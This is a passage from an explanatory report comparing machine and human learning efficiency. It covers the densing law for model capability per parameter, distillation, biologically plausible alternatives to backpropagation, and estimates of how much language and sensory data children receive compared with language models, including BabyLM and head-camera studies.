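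Among 29 openly available models, density rose from below 0.1 for Meta's Llama-1, released in February 2023, to about 3 for the best models of 2024. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The "densing law" is the claim that this exponential growth will continue. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives a later estimate of the doubling time, 3.5 months for the period up to April 2025. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a fixed score falls about elevenfold in a year.

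Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the gain to more and better training data. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. But the quantity of data alone can't explain the gain. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 7 billion parameters could shrink to about 3.8 billion with the same loss if it were trained on that much more data. That is less than a twofold reduction, while density rose about thirtyfold. The rest must come from cleaner data, better methods or inflated scores. Xiao and colleagues warn that some developers include material resembling the tests in pretraining, which can inflate scores.

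Prices suggest slower progress. A model that needs an eleventh of the parameters should cost far less to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, but that better algorithms account for only about a threefold fall. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for an estimate of this kind. Price doesn't depend only on size, since a small model may write longer answers, but the gap between threefold and elevenfold is a reason to treat the elevenfold figure as a high estimate.

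Models of a given size have barely improved at storing plain facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 questions, many of them very obscure, such as the founding year of a minor college. A model can't work out such answers by reasoning, so it must have stored them. Across 100 open models, accuracy at a given size rose by about 1.6 percentage points a year, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law would have predicted about 15 points.

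In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's analysis and found serious faults. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and after corrections, Li's estimate of the size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. But the lack of progress over time held up in every check they tried. They also point out that this result doesn't refute the densing law for other abilities, because Xiao and colleagues were not measuring recall of rare facts.

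Developers have therefore learned to fit more skill into each parameter, but apparently not more facts. If so, Hinton's ratio for factual knowledge has probably changed little since 2023, and storing many more obscure facts requires a larger model.

### Distillation

Some of the gain in skill comes from distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's output. The large model might write worked solutions for the small one to imitate, or supply its probabilities for every possible next token. The probabilities are especially useful because they show which other tokens were plausible, while ordinary text shows only the one that came next.

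Distillation makes density hard to interpret because density counts only the small model's parameters. The large model that produced the training material may have had many times as many, and it also had to be trained. Developers can also shrink a model by overtraining it, using far more than the 20 or so tokens per parameter that make the best use of training computation. One version of Llama-3 has 8 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that these two techniques together can cut the computation needed to run a model by a factor of ten, but require 10 to 100 times as much training computation.

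Distillation doesn't always raise density. Xiao and colleagues compared several models made by distilling or pruning larger ones (pruning means removing the less important parts of a network). Only one, Google's Gemma-2-9B, was denser than the model it came from. The researchers suspect that the others had too little training after they were shrunk.

If a distilled model performs a skill well, that skill can fit into a small number of connections. But a larger network had already done much of the learning, so the distilled model's success isn't proof that backpropagation could have found the skill from ordinary text with so few connections.

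## Is the brain's learning rule worse than backpropagation?

Researchers can't test Hinton's claim directly because the brain's learning rule is unknown. They have invented rules that a brain could plausibly follow and compared those with backpropagation. Backpropagation has usually performed better on hard tasks, often by a wide margin, but the brain may use a different rule from the ones tested.

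### Why exact backpropagation looks implausible in a brain

Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, wrote in 1989 that the brain was unlikely to use backpropagation. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* reviews the case against the idea, much of which concerns how an error could get back to the connections that caused it.

In the earlier example, a network has one hidden unit, its second weight is 3, and its output is 2 too low. Backpropagation multiplies the output's rate of −2 by the weight of 3 to get −6 for the hidden unit. A computer can look up that weight, but in a brain it would be the strength of a synapse from the hidden cell to the output cell, which carries signals only forwards. The brain would need a second connection of the same strength in the other direction, and would have to keep the two equal as learning changed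 them. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem.

Backpropagation's timing would also be difficult for the brain. It has separate forward and backward phases, and each unit must keep its forward value until its error arrives. In a computer, the errors pass back without altering the units' activity. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) points out that no known feedback mechanism in the brain works this way. Backpropagation also needs global coordination. Something must compare the output with the right answer, and the layers must then work in sequence, but a neuron has access only to signals from its neighbours.

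The essay *Brains and backprop* summarises Hinton's answers to several of these objections. One is that the brain doesn't need a teacher to supply right answers, because it can learn by predicting one part of its input from the rest, much as language models do. In 2020 Timothy Lillicrap, Hinton and others addressed the problem of error signals. They argued that the cortex's many feedback connections could change the activity of cells at lower levels, and that the size of the change could serve as the error.

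Suppose a cell fires 10 times a second in response to what the eyes see, and feedback from a higher area then raises this to 12. The increase means the cell should have been more active, so it strengthens the synapses that were bringing it signals. The cell needs no separate channel for errors. According to *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (Jang, Flores and colleagues, 2026), such differences over time can closely approximate the errors that backpropagation computes.

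### Four rules a brain could follow

Feedback alignment, which Lillicrap and colleagues published in 2016, sends errors back through fixed random weights instead of copied ones. With a random weight of 1.7, the hidden unit in the example would receive −2 × 1.7 = −3.4 instead of −6, which is the wrong size but the right direction. If the random weight were negative, the first weight would at first move the wrong way. Networks still learn, because the random feedback pushes the hidden unit's activity in a consistent direction, and the second weight, which learns from that activity, gradually takes the same sign as the random weight. Quanta Magazine reports that this works for simple problems, but that deeper networks need much more data than with backpropagation because each correction is less accurate.

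In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of its neighbour, and separate error units register the difference. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, use a version with three steps:

1. The network holds its input units at the stimulus and its output units at the correct answer.
2. The units in between adjust their activity until the total squared prediction error stops falling.
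3. Each connection changes in proportion to the error that remains at its far end, multiplied by the activity at its near end.

Both quantities in the last step are available at the synapse. Beren Millidge told Quanta Magazine that a suitable set-up gets extremely close to backpropagation's corrections. But it is slower, because the network needs many rounds of adjustment for each backward pass in backpropagation, and an animal under attack may not have time for them.

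Equilibrium propagation, from Yoshua Bengio's team in 2017, also lets the network settle, but twice. The network first settles on an answer by itself. A nudge then moves the output slightly towards the correct answer, the effect spreads back, and the network settles again. Each connection changes by the difference between how strongly its two ends were active together before and after the nudge. With a very small nudge, this gives the same correction as backpropagation. Bartunov and colleagues doubt that any settling process is fast enough for a brain that has to act in real time.

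Hinton's proposal, the forward-forward algorithm of 2022, replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. The network is given a real example, such as a picture of a 7 with the label "7", and a false one, such as the same picture with the label "4". Each layer adjusts its own weights to be more active for the real example and less active for the false one, without information from the layers above. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the method misclassified about 1.4% of images, roughly as many as backpropagation does with a similar network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, it misclassified 41 to 46%, compared with 37 to 39% for backpropagation. Hinton thought it unlikely to replace backpropagation where electricity is plentiful.

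### From digits to harder tasks

Small tests make these rules look better than they are. Bartunov and colleagues, who included Hinton and Lillicrap, tested feedback alignment and several forms of target propagation on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 categories. In target propagation, extra feedback connections learn to run the network in reverse. They start from the correct answer and compute what each layer's activity should have been, and each layer then adjusts its weights to bring its activity closer to that target.

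Some alternatives came close to backpropagation on the two easier sets. On ImageNet, the network's first guess was wrong 71% of the time with backpropagation, 93% with feedback alignment and 98 to 99% with target propagation. Random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time. Backpropagation's error rate was high by the standards of 2018, but only partly because the team had removed weight sharing. Image networks with weight sharing apply the same small set of weights to every part of a picture, which neurons can't do. A network that did share weights was still wrong 64% of the time.

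The gap was probably smaller than those figures suggest. Bartunov and colleagues note that researchers had spent years finding designs and settings that suit backpropagation, but had done little of this work for the alternatives. Later in 2018, *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* reported results approaching backpropagation's on ImageNet, using feedback connections that match the forward ones in sign (strengthening or weakening) but not in size. Matching only the signs removes most of the weight transport problem, though a brain would still have to keep them matched.

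Pieter Roelfsema's group found another promising rule, which combines two signals that neuroscientists have observed in animals. Attention marks the neurons responsible for an action, and a burst of dopamine signals throughout the brain that the result was better than expected. Only the marked neurons then change. Roelfsema told Quanta Magazine that the rule trains deep networks two to three times more slowly than backpropagation.

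More recent models are closer to real anatomy. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) simulates areas of cortex in which one group of cells represents the world and another represents errors, with wiring based on the visual cortex of macaques. The cells learn continuously, with no separate phases. To test whether errors could travel through several areas, the team had the model imitate randomly wired networks of up to five layers, and it did as well as an ordinary network trained by backpropagation. Two rival models, which calculate errors on the branches of individual cells, did worse once errors had to cross more than two areas.

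But the tasks were tiny. One simulated circuit, which learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, had five cells of each type. To save computing time, the team set the error connections to a noisy copy of the forward ones instead of having the model learn them. Even small differences between error cells disrupted learning. Max and colleagues say predictive coding can train networks with many layers, and that related methods have worked on larger sets of data. They also say that backpropagation is in practice still the only way anyone trains artificial networks for complex tasks. So the evidence from scaling favours backpropagation over every known alternative, but most of these rules are attempts to approximate it, and we can learn little from a poor approximation about the learning rule the brain evolved.

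### A brain-like rule that does better on small tasks

Song and colleagues reject the assumption that the brain should approximate backpropagation. They argue that when a predictive coding network settles fully before its weights change, it follows a different principle, which they call prospective configuration. The network first finds the pattern of activity it should have had, then changes its weights to make that pattern more likely.

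Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, because of an injured ear. The bear should stop expecting the sound and keep expecting the smell. Song and colleagues model this with one input, one hidden unit and two outputs, all joined by weights of 1. If the units simply add up their inputs, one learning step at a rate of 0.2 gives these predictions:

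| | Sound (should be 0) | Smell (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 |
| After one step of backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After one step of prospective configuration | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Backpropagation lowers both the weight to the sound and the weight into the hidden unit, and the second change also reduces the expectation of salmon. In prospective configuration, the hidden unit first settles at two-thirds, a compromise among its input, the missing sound and the smell. It then predicts too little salmon, so the network strengthens the connection to the smell, which makes up for most of the loss. Backpropagation makes more progress in this one step, but for each unit of correction to the sound, it lowers the prediction of the smell by 0.56, compared with 0.17 for prospective configuration.

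Song and colleagues then tested whether less interference improves learning. Most of the tests used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. Prospective configuration did better than backpropagation when the network had few examples of each type of clothing, and when it had to update its weights after each picture instead of averaging over a batch. It also forgot less when training switched back and forth between two sets of five categories, and adapted faster when the researchers repeatedly shuffled half the labels. It also beat backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and on three simple control tasks. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each rule, which made the comparison fairer.

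These results are good evidence that backpropagation isn't the best rule in every situation, and that it is weak in some situations animals face. They are much weaker evidence about large models, since the standard Fashion-MNIST network had just 32 units in each hidden layer. Song and colleagues chose small networks because large ones reach over 95% accuracy on this task whatever the learning rule, which left no room for a difference. So on this easy task, larger networks made up for a worse rule. Prospective configuration also needed about 60 rounds of settling for each update in most tests, though the team cites later work that makes it about as fast as backpropagation.

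Prospective configuration also fits some human behaviour that backpropagation doesn't explain. In one experiment, people moved a stick against a sideways push whose direction depended on whether the background was blue or red. Later they felt the "blue" push against a red background, and afterwards they behaved differently when the background was blue. They had apparently inferred the blue context from the push alone and updated what they knew about it. Prospective configuration reproduces this because the push activates the hidden unit for "blue", so its connections can change. Under backpropagation that unit stays inactive, so its connections don't change. However, a large language model trained with backpropagation can also infer a hidden context from recent events in its prompt, so the result is evidence against backpropagation in very small networks, not in every network it can train.

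### What the optimizer adds

Comparisons like these also depend on what else counts as part of the learning rule. Backpropagation only computes the rate at which the error would change with each weight. A separate procedure, the optimizer, sets how far each weight moves. In the two-weight network described earlier, the rates were −12 and −2, so the simplest optimizer moves the first weight six times as far as the second. Adam, introduced in 2014, became the standard choice for language models. It keeps a running average of each weight's rate and divides it by the rate's typical size, so on its first step it would move both weights by the same amount. Muon, a newer optimizer used for some recent large models, treats all the weights between two layers as a single grid and evens out the change across it so that a few strong patterns don't dominate weaker ones.

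When Hinton compares backpropagation with the brain, he is comparing the whole training method, including the optimizer. Optimizers can work with other learning rules too, and Bartunov and colleagues used Adam with every rule they tested. Song and colleagues used Adam only for CIFAR-10. Erratic updates were part of backpropagation's problem in their other tests, and Adam's averaging might have steadied those updates.

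### Error signals in living cortex

Until recently, the debate about the brain relied mostly on simulations and anatomy. Brains clearly have global signals such as dopamine, but according to MIT, neuroscientists doubted that living circuits were precise enough to send tailored signals to individual neurons. Francioni and colleagues tested this in mice, in the *Nature* paper *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites*. Nobody knows how a given neuron contributes to a normal behaviour, so the team chose the contributions themselves. They picked two intermingled groups of four or five neurons in a deep layer of the cortex, connected them to a brain–computer interface, and rewarded the mice for controlling those neurons' activity.

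The researchers then recorded signals in the neurons' dendrites, the branches on which a cell receives input. Each neuron's signal was positive or negative depending on whether its activity helped or hindered the task, even though the two kinds of neuron were side by side. The signals predicted how activity would change as the mice learned, and when the researchers disturbed the signals with light, the mice learned less well.

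The cortex can evidently send neighbouring neurons signals to change in opposite directions, which removes one of the strongest objections to backpropagation in the brain. But feedback alignment, predictive coding and target propagation also need neuron-specific signals, so the finding isn't evidence for backpropagation over these alternatives. The chosen neurons controlled the reward directly, which makes them more like a network's output layer than its hidden layers. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the brain can pass accurate errors back through a long chain of areas, which is what makes backpropagation so powerful. Max and colleagues add that nobody has yet shown the result extends beyond this task.

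Other recordings suggest that the brain does not use strict backpropagation. The conference abstract *Target learning rather than backpropagation explains learning in the mammalian neocortex* (2025) contrasts two theories. In backpropagation, a neuron changes its synapses to reduce an error. In target learning, feedback pushes the neuron to the activity it should have, and the neuron then changes its synapses until it reaches that activity without the push. Max and colleagues agree that recordings from the deep cortex fit a strong push better than a weak one. Song and colleagues' rule is closely related to target propagation, so these recordings give the rule some indirect support.

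The two theories may be less opposed than they sound. The model by Max and colleagues behaves like backpropagation when its error cells affect the other cells weakly, and like target learning when they affect them strongly. Some of the networks learned well even when their weight changes were at right angles to those backpropagation would make. Even if the brain uses target learning, it might learn no better than backpropagation would in the same circuits.

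### Hardware, priors and rewards

Backpropagation succeeds on present-day machines partly because it suits their hardware. Its two passes consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which graphics processing units (GPUs) do extremely fast. Some other rules need the network to settle, which a GPU has to simulate step by step but a physical system might do by itself. Song and colleagues expect that analog hardware could make such rules faster than backpropagation. Bartunov and colleagues couldn't test one form of feedback alignment on ImageNet because it needed more memory than their 16-gigabyte GPU had, but that limit has no bearing on how well a brain would learn by the same rule. Hardware doesn't fully explain backpropagation's success, though, because the ImageNet comparison measured errors after long training, not speed, and the alternatives still did far worse.

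Inferring that the brain has a better learning rule because people learn from little data is just as risky. Byrnes offers the best version of that argument. He grants that a teenager's earlier experience makes a direct comparison with self-driving cars unfair, but points out that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, books and videos and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, Byrnes says, somebody would have used it. This shows that the whole brain can do something no current system can, but not which part of the brain is responsible.

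Architecture is one alternative explanation. Benjamin Grewe, a neuroscientist in Zurich, told Nickl in *How AI Can Learn Better* (2026) that it makes no sense for every synapse in the brain to learn from every task, as every parameter does in most networks. He wants networks with specialised modules, where only the relevant modules change. His argument is a good reason to doubt standard designs, but some large language models already use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and their developers train them by backpropagation. Grewe's own systems, which use local learning rules, so far predict fairly simple things, such as the motion of bodies under gravity.

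The order of experience also matters. University of Utah Health's *New Study Uses Neural Networks to Reveal How Experience Shapes Learning* (2026) describes mice and neural networks that learned to respond only to certain patterns in time. Both did better on the complex task if they had started with a simpler one, and both made predictable errors after badly structured training. Children often learn simple tasks before complex ones, so people may get more from each experience without having a better learning rule.

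Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who leads the research organisation Convergent Research, suspects that the most important thing evolution found was the brain's reward functions, the built-in measures of success that guide learning. A language model is pretrained on one simple objective, predicting the next token, whereas Marblestone thinks evolution has given the brain many objectives, which differ between regions and change as a child grows. For example, a newborn's preference for face-like patterns makes it spend a lot of time looking at faces. This gives the cortex plenty of data for learning to tell people apart, and an inborn pleasure in smiles can start to teach the baby how to get along with them. Such rewards could help the brain learn more from each hour of experience, whatever rule it uses to change its synapses.

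The size of the genome makes this plausible. Its three billion letters, at two bits each, hold about six billion bits. That is far too little to specify the strengths of 100 trillion synapses, but ample for a learning rule and thousands of reward functions. The genome could also hold a very good learning rule, though, so we can conclude only that evolution could have worked this way. Nobody has a full list of the brain's rewards or has trained a large network on them to see how much less data it needs.

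The three explanations have different consequences for forecasts. *Brains and backprop* argues that if the brain uses backpropagation, human-level AI is mainly an engineering problem and could come soon, but if evolution could have used it and found something better, researchers still have a major discovery to make. Under Marblestone's proposal, human-level AI might not be close even if the brain uses something very similar to backpropagation, because developers could still lack the rewards that make it efficient. Grewe rejects backpropagation and thinks AI needs a fundamentally new approach, yet he expects that within five to ten years, systems will explain complex situations at least as well as people do.

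## How much more data do machines need than people?

People seem to learn from far less data than machines do, which is the best reason to think brains have something machines lack. A leading language model trains on at least 50,000 times as many words as a person hears and reads while growing up. But if we count everything a child sees, the child may take in more information than the model.

### Counting words

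In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in 200 million tokens by adulthood, assuming they hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, 16 waking hours a day for 18 years comes to 210 million words. That is 280 million tokens by OpenAI's rule of thumb, but the gap between this and Patel's figure is much smaller than the other uncertainties. His range for leading models starts at 10 trillion tokens, which is 50,000 times his figure for a person, and 200 trillion tokens would be a million times that figure.

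People also vary a lot in how much language they take in. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that a child surrounded by talk hears up to a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. A 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week might have reached 400 million. A child in a home with little speech hears about 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by five. Frank compared these figures with the training data of models of the time, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.6 trillion tokens, and put the gap between models and children at four or five orders of magnitude.

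A training set of 20 trillion tokens contains about 15 trillion words. That is nearly 40,000 times as many as Frank's keen reader has taken in, and 2.5 million times as many as the five-year-old who hears little speech. Yet Frank points out that even such a child can learn the rules of a new board game.

The gap has grown since 2023 because developers train models on more text to make better products, not because machines have become worse at learning. That text also teaches the models law, medicine and dozens of languages, which no five-year-old knows. A ratio of total words therefore compares learners with very different skills. It measures how much text machines get, which may be far more than they need to learn any one thing a child can do.

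### Adding sight

Children also see, hear and touch. In 2024 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, estimated how much data vision adds. He assumed that the two optic nerves together have 2 million fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, so the eyes would deliver about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes. A language model trained on ten trillion tokens of text, at two bytes each, receives 2 × 10¹³ bytes. On these figures, a four-year-old has received about 58 times as much data as the model.

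LeCun's rate per fibre is probably too high. Measurements of guinea-pig retinas suggest about 10 bits a second for each fibre, and there are eight bits in a byte. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so the second adds perhaps 20% to what the first delivers. With these corrections, the sum for a 12-year-old is:

- One million fibres × 10 bits × 1.2 gives 12 million bits a second.
- A child has been awake for about 200 million seconds by the age of 12, which makes 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits.
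- A text corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information each, contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits.

The child's eyes have delivered 15 times as much information as the text contains. Under LeCun's assumptions, extended to age 12, the ratio for the same corpus would be 43.

Even the lower figure overstates how much information the child receives. Four bits per token is roughly what remains of text after removing what a good reader could predict, but nobody has corrected the figure for sight as thoroughly. By this count, a child who looks at a bedroom wall for an hour receives 43 billion bits, yet the child learns almost nothing from them.

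Patel thinks all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood is equivalent to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. A hundred billion tokens would be about 265 for every waking second, so each token would represent about 45,000 bits from the retina. At that figure, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens still gets 200 times as much data as a person. The two estimates differ by a factor of 3,000, mainly because nobody knows how much of what the eye sends is worth learning from.

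### People who cannot see or hear

Patel and Byrnes both doubt that human intelligence comes from rich sensory data. Byrnes thinks that sight supplies more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, and sight and hearing together more than 99.5%. But people who are born blind or are deafblind are as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that directly require a missing sense. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, and that this is evidently enough.

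This is a strong objection to the idea that people learn quickly because they see so much, but it doesn't restore the ratio of 50,000. If half a percent of the sensory data remains, a deafblind 12-year-old has still received about 1.2 × 10¹³ bits, so the text corpus is only about 13 times larger. Touch may also be more informative per bit than text, because people choose what to touch and feel the result at once, though much touch data is repetitive. Byrnes also points out that leading models train on images as well as text, and a fair count would have to include those in the machine's total.

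### What the genome can supply

Another defence of machines is that people have a head start. On this view, evolution has already done the equivalent of pretraining, and a lifetime of learning is more like fine-tuning.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to contain a pretrained network. Even at 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters can store two trillion bits, over 300 times the genome's six billion. Only 1 to 2% of the genome codes for proteins, and much of the rest that matters has nothing to do with the brain.

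But evolution could have passed on very short instructions that make learning faster. Weight sharing, which made image networks more accurate in the comparison by Bartunov and colleagues, takes only a few lines of code. A network without it has to learn to recognise an edge separately in each part of the picture. So the size of the genome limits how much evolution can specify, but it doesn't set the same limit on how much data those instructions save.

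Frank mentions two head starts that psychologists have proposed. Infants might be born with some knowledge of objects, agents and events, or their brains might be structured to acquire it quickly. Patel accepts that evolution probably found good settings and goals for learning, which is close to Marblestone's view about rewards, but he claims that the learning itself still happens within a lifetime.

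He also has an argument that doesn't depend on the genome. If pretraining only makes up for evolution, a pretrained model should learn its next skill about as easily as an educated adult does. Instead, developers hire hundreds of experts to write worked examples and marking schemes for each skill. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a common method of reinforcement learning has the model try each problem hundreds or thousands of times.

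This is better evidence of a real gap than the word count, because both learners start with an education. But it still measures what developers choose to spend. Extra attempts are cheap for them, and a model that can learn an unfamiliar notation from its prompt may not always need further training.

### A child's ration of words

Limiting the data that machines train on is a more direct way to find out how much they need. The BabyLM challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, does this with text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), by Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, gives the 2026 rules, which allow up to 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another, and add a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. At Frank's upper rate, a child hears 10 million words in ten months and 100 million in a little over eight years.

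Models may read the text more than once, but the organisers now cap total reading, including repeats, at ten times the word limit, according to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). Children hear most sentences once, so models can get more exposure to language than the word limit suggests. Speech to or by children makes up 29% of the standard 100-million-word corpus, and the rest includes children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles.

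The main test of grammar, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, report that the best model in the work they reviewed scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winners in the contest's first year beat Llama 2, a Meta model trained on vastly more text, on the contest's evaluation.

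For ordinary grammar, then, the gap is fairly small. Ten times as much text added five percentage points. If that pace held, a model would reach 90% with about 600 million words. That is 12 times the 50 million words a child has heard by the age of five, when several studies find that children's grammar is close to an adult's. The true ratio is probably higher, because the gains shrink as the amount of text grows.

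Some rarer constructions are much harder for these models. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", not the first. Bazin and colleagues found that models did barely better than chance at forming questions, and that going from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help. More text of the same kind might never be enough, or the ability might appear suddenly at some larger amount. But *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) found that models from the 2024 contest had learned a variety of constructions, including some that look identical on the surface.

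Knowledge of the world is weaker still. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) describes a model that ranked sixth of 55 entries in the 2026 contest's 100-million-word track. Its score of 59.5% on a test of basic world knowledge was the highest in the track, but guessing would give 50%. On a test about everyday physical actions, it scored 36.2%, slightly below the 37.5% expected from guessing.

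The 10-million-word track has the same weakness. Its leading entries scored between 36% and 41% on the physical test. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an automated research system design and train an entry. That entry led the public rankings on 8 September 2026, less than half a point ahead of the best entry from another team.

Models trained on this little data also can't do in-context learning reliably. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the mechanism behind it develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 12 to 25 times what Patel thinks a person gets by adulthood, and 300 to 600 times what Frank's least talked-to child hears by age five. These ratios are lower bounds, because a model that has just acquired the mechanism is still far less flexible than a child learning a new game.

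Several attempts to make training more like childhood have failed. BabyLM entrants have often ordered the text from simple to complex, but this hasn't consistently helped, whereas better architectures and training objectives have. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training on speech addressed to children rather than text such as Wikipedia. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry learning from images and text beat the organisers' own models. The only such entry in 2025 scored 27% on the visual tests, against 49% or more for the organisers' models. Learning from a teacher model's feedback also worked worse than ordinary pretraining.

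Frank suggested that children might learn efficiently because they can see what people are talking about and take part in conversations. The contest results are only weak evidence against him, because captioned photographs and a language model that grades stories are poor substitutes for a child's everyday surroundings and conversations with a parent.

### Through a child's eyes

Researchers can get closer to a child's experience by putting a camera on the child's head. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) credits Vong and colleagues (2024) with the first model to learn connections between words and objects from such recordings, using 61 hours from a single child. Each training example paired something an adult said with a video frame from the same moment. Training made the model's internal representations of words and images more alike when they matched and less alike when they didn't. The model could then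 match words with pictures it had never seen. In *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, Vong and Lake repeated the work using recordings from two more children and got broadly similar results, though accuracy varied.

In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models on 2,441 hours of recordings from 48 children, or about seven months of one child's waking life. Their best model chose the right picture out of four for 81.6% of test questions about common objects, but its vision came from a network trained on 1.7 billion internet images. When the vision was learned only from the children's recordings, accuracy was far lower, though still above chance. So a few months of experience is enough for a learner that already sees well to match names to common objects, but learning to see well from the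 same recordings is harder.

The speech referred to something visible in only about 10% of the pairs, and training on those alone raised accuracy to 88.8%. A learner that can filter out the rest can therefore do better with a tenth of the data. Toddlers are good at noticing what a speaker is attending to, which may help them filter in this way. The model couldn't do this itself, so the researchers used a large commercial model to pick out the useful pairs.

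At one year old, children know few of the test words, despite having had more hours of experience than any of the models, but their vocabulary then grows much faster than the models' does. Frank and colleagues suggest that better memory, attention and social understanding may explain the faster growth. If they are right, children learn more efficiently as they grow, so a single ratio can't describe their efficiency.

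Results on basic vision are more encouraging for machines. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a world model on 868 hours of infant video, about three months of waking experience. The model receives one frame and a tenth of another from less than half a second later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. To do this well, it has to infer what is moving and how. The researchers can find an object by shifting one small patch in the model's input and checking which other parts of the predicted frame move with it.

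At following motion and separating objects, the model was competitive with systems trained on human labels or simulated examples. It was also over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was further away. A version trained on only 132 hours of footage from one child did nearly as well on most tasks. Other learning methods did much worse with the same kind of footage, so part of the gap in vision comes from the method rather than a shortage of data.

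However, Aw and colleagues didn't test children on the same tasks, and assumed that people would get almost everything right. They also didn't test the model for object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists. Models trained on infant video may also generalize poorly. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) reports that a model trained on recordings from three babies did very poorly on first-person video filmed by adults, who see the world from higher up and go to many more places.

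### Which ratio to use

The table gives the machine's data as a multiple of the person's. The figures for grammar, in-context learning and vision are estimates of how much data a machine needs to acquire one ability. The other figures compare how much data the machine and the person receive.

| What is counted | Machine relative to person | Comparison it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Language tokens by adulthood | 50,000 to 1,000,000 | Text supplied to a broadly knowledgeable model |
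| Words by age five, in a home with little speech | 2,500,000 | The least language a child can manage with |
| All the senses, in Patel's tokens | About 200 | A person's whole experience, if most sensory detail is redundant |
| Signals from the eyes by age 12, in bits | 1/15 | The most a sighted child could have learned from |
| Signals from the eyes by age four, on LeCun's figures | 1/58 | The same, with a generous rate per nerve fibre |
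| Senses other than sight and hearing by age 12, in bits | 13 or more | Deafblind people |
| Attempts at each practice problem | Hundreds to thousands | Adding a skill after a general education |
| Words needed for ordinary grammar | 12 or more | Learning the common patterns of a language |
| Tokens before in-context learning appears | 12 to 600 | The beginnings of flexible learning |
| Video needed for motion, depth and object outlines | Possibly 1 or less | Basic vision |

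## Who learns faster when people and machines face the same new task?

We can compare how efficiently people and machines learn by giving both the same unfamiliar task and counting how much experience each needs to master it. This is a cleaner test than comparing the total data each has seen in its lifetime. Networks that start from random parameters usually do far worse than people on this test. Pretrained models do much better, and the best of them now learn some unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people.

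### Games without familiar cues

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on what they already know. They built a simple game in which a character has to collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink monster. They then redrew it to make several versions that hid familiar cues but kept the layout, goal and shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, told only to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible.

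| What the researchers changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replaced the key, door, monster and other objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background patterns hid which surfaces were solid | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading looks (the monster became a coin, for example) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
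| No two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hid where the objects were | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues above were missing at once | 20 | 40 |

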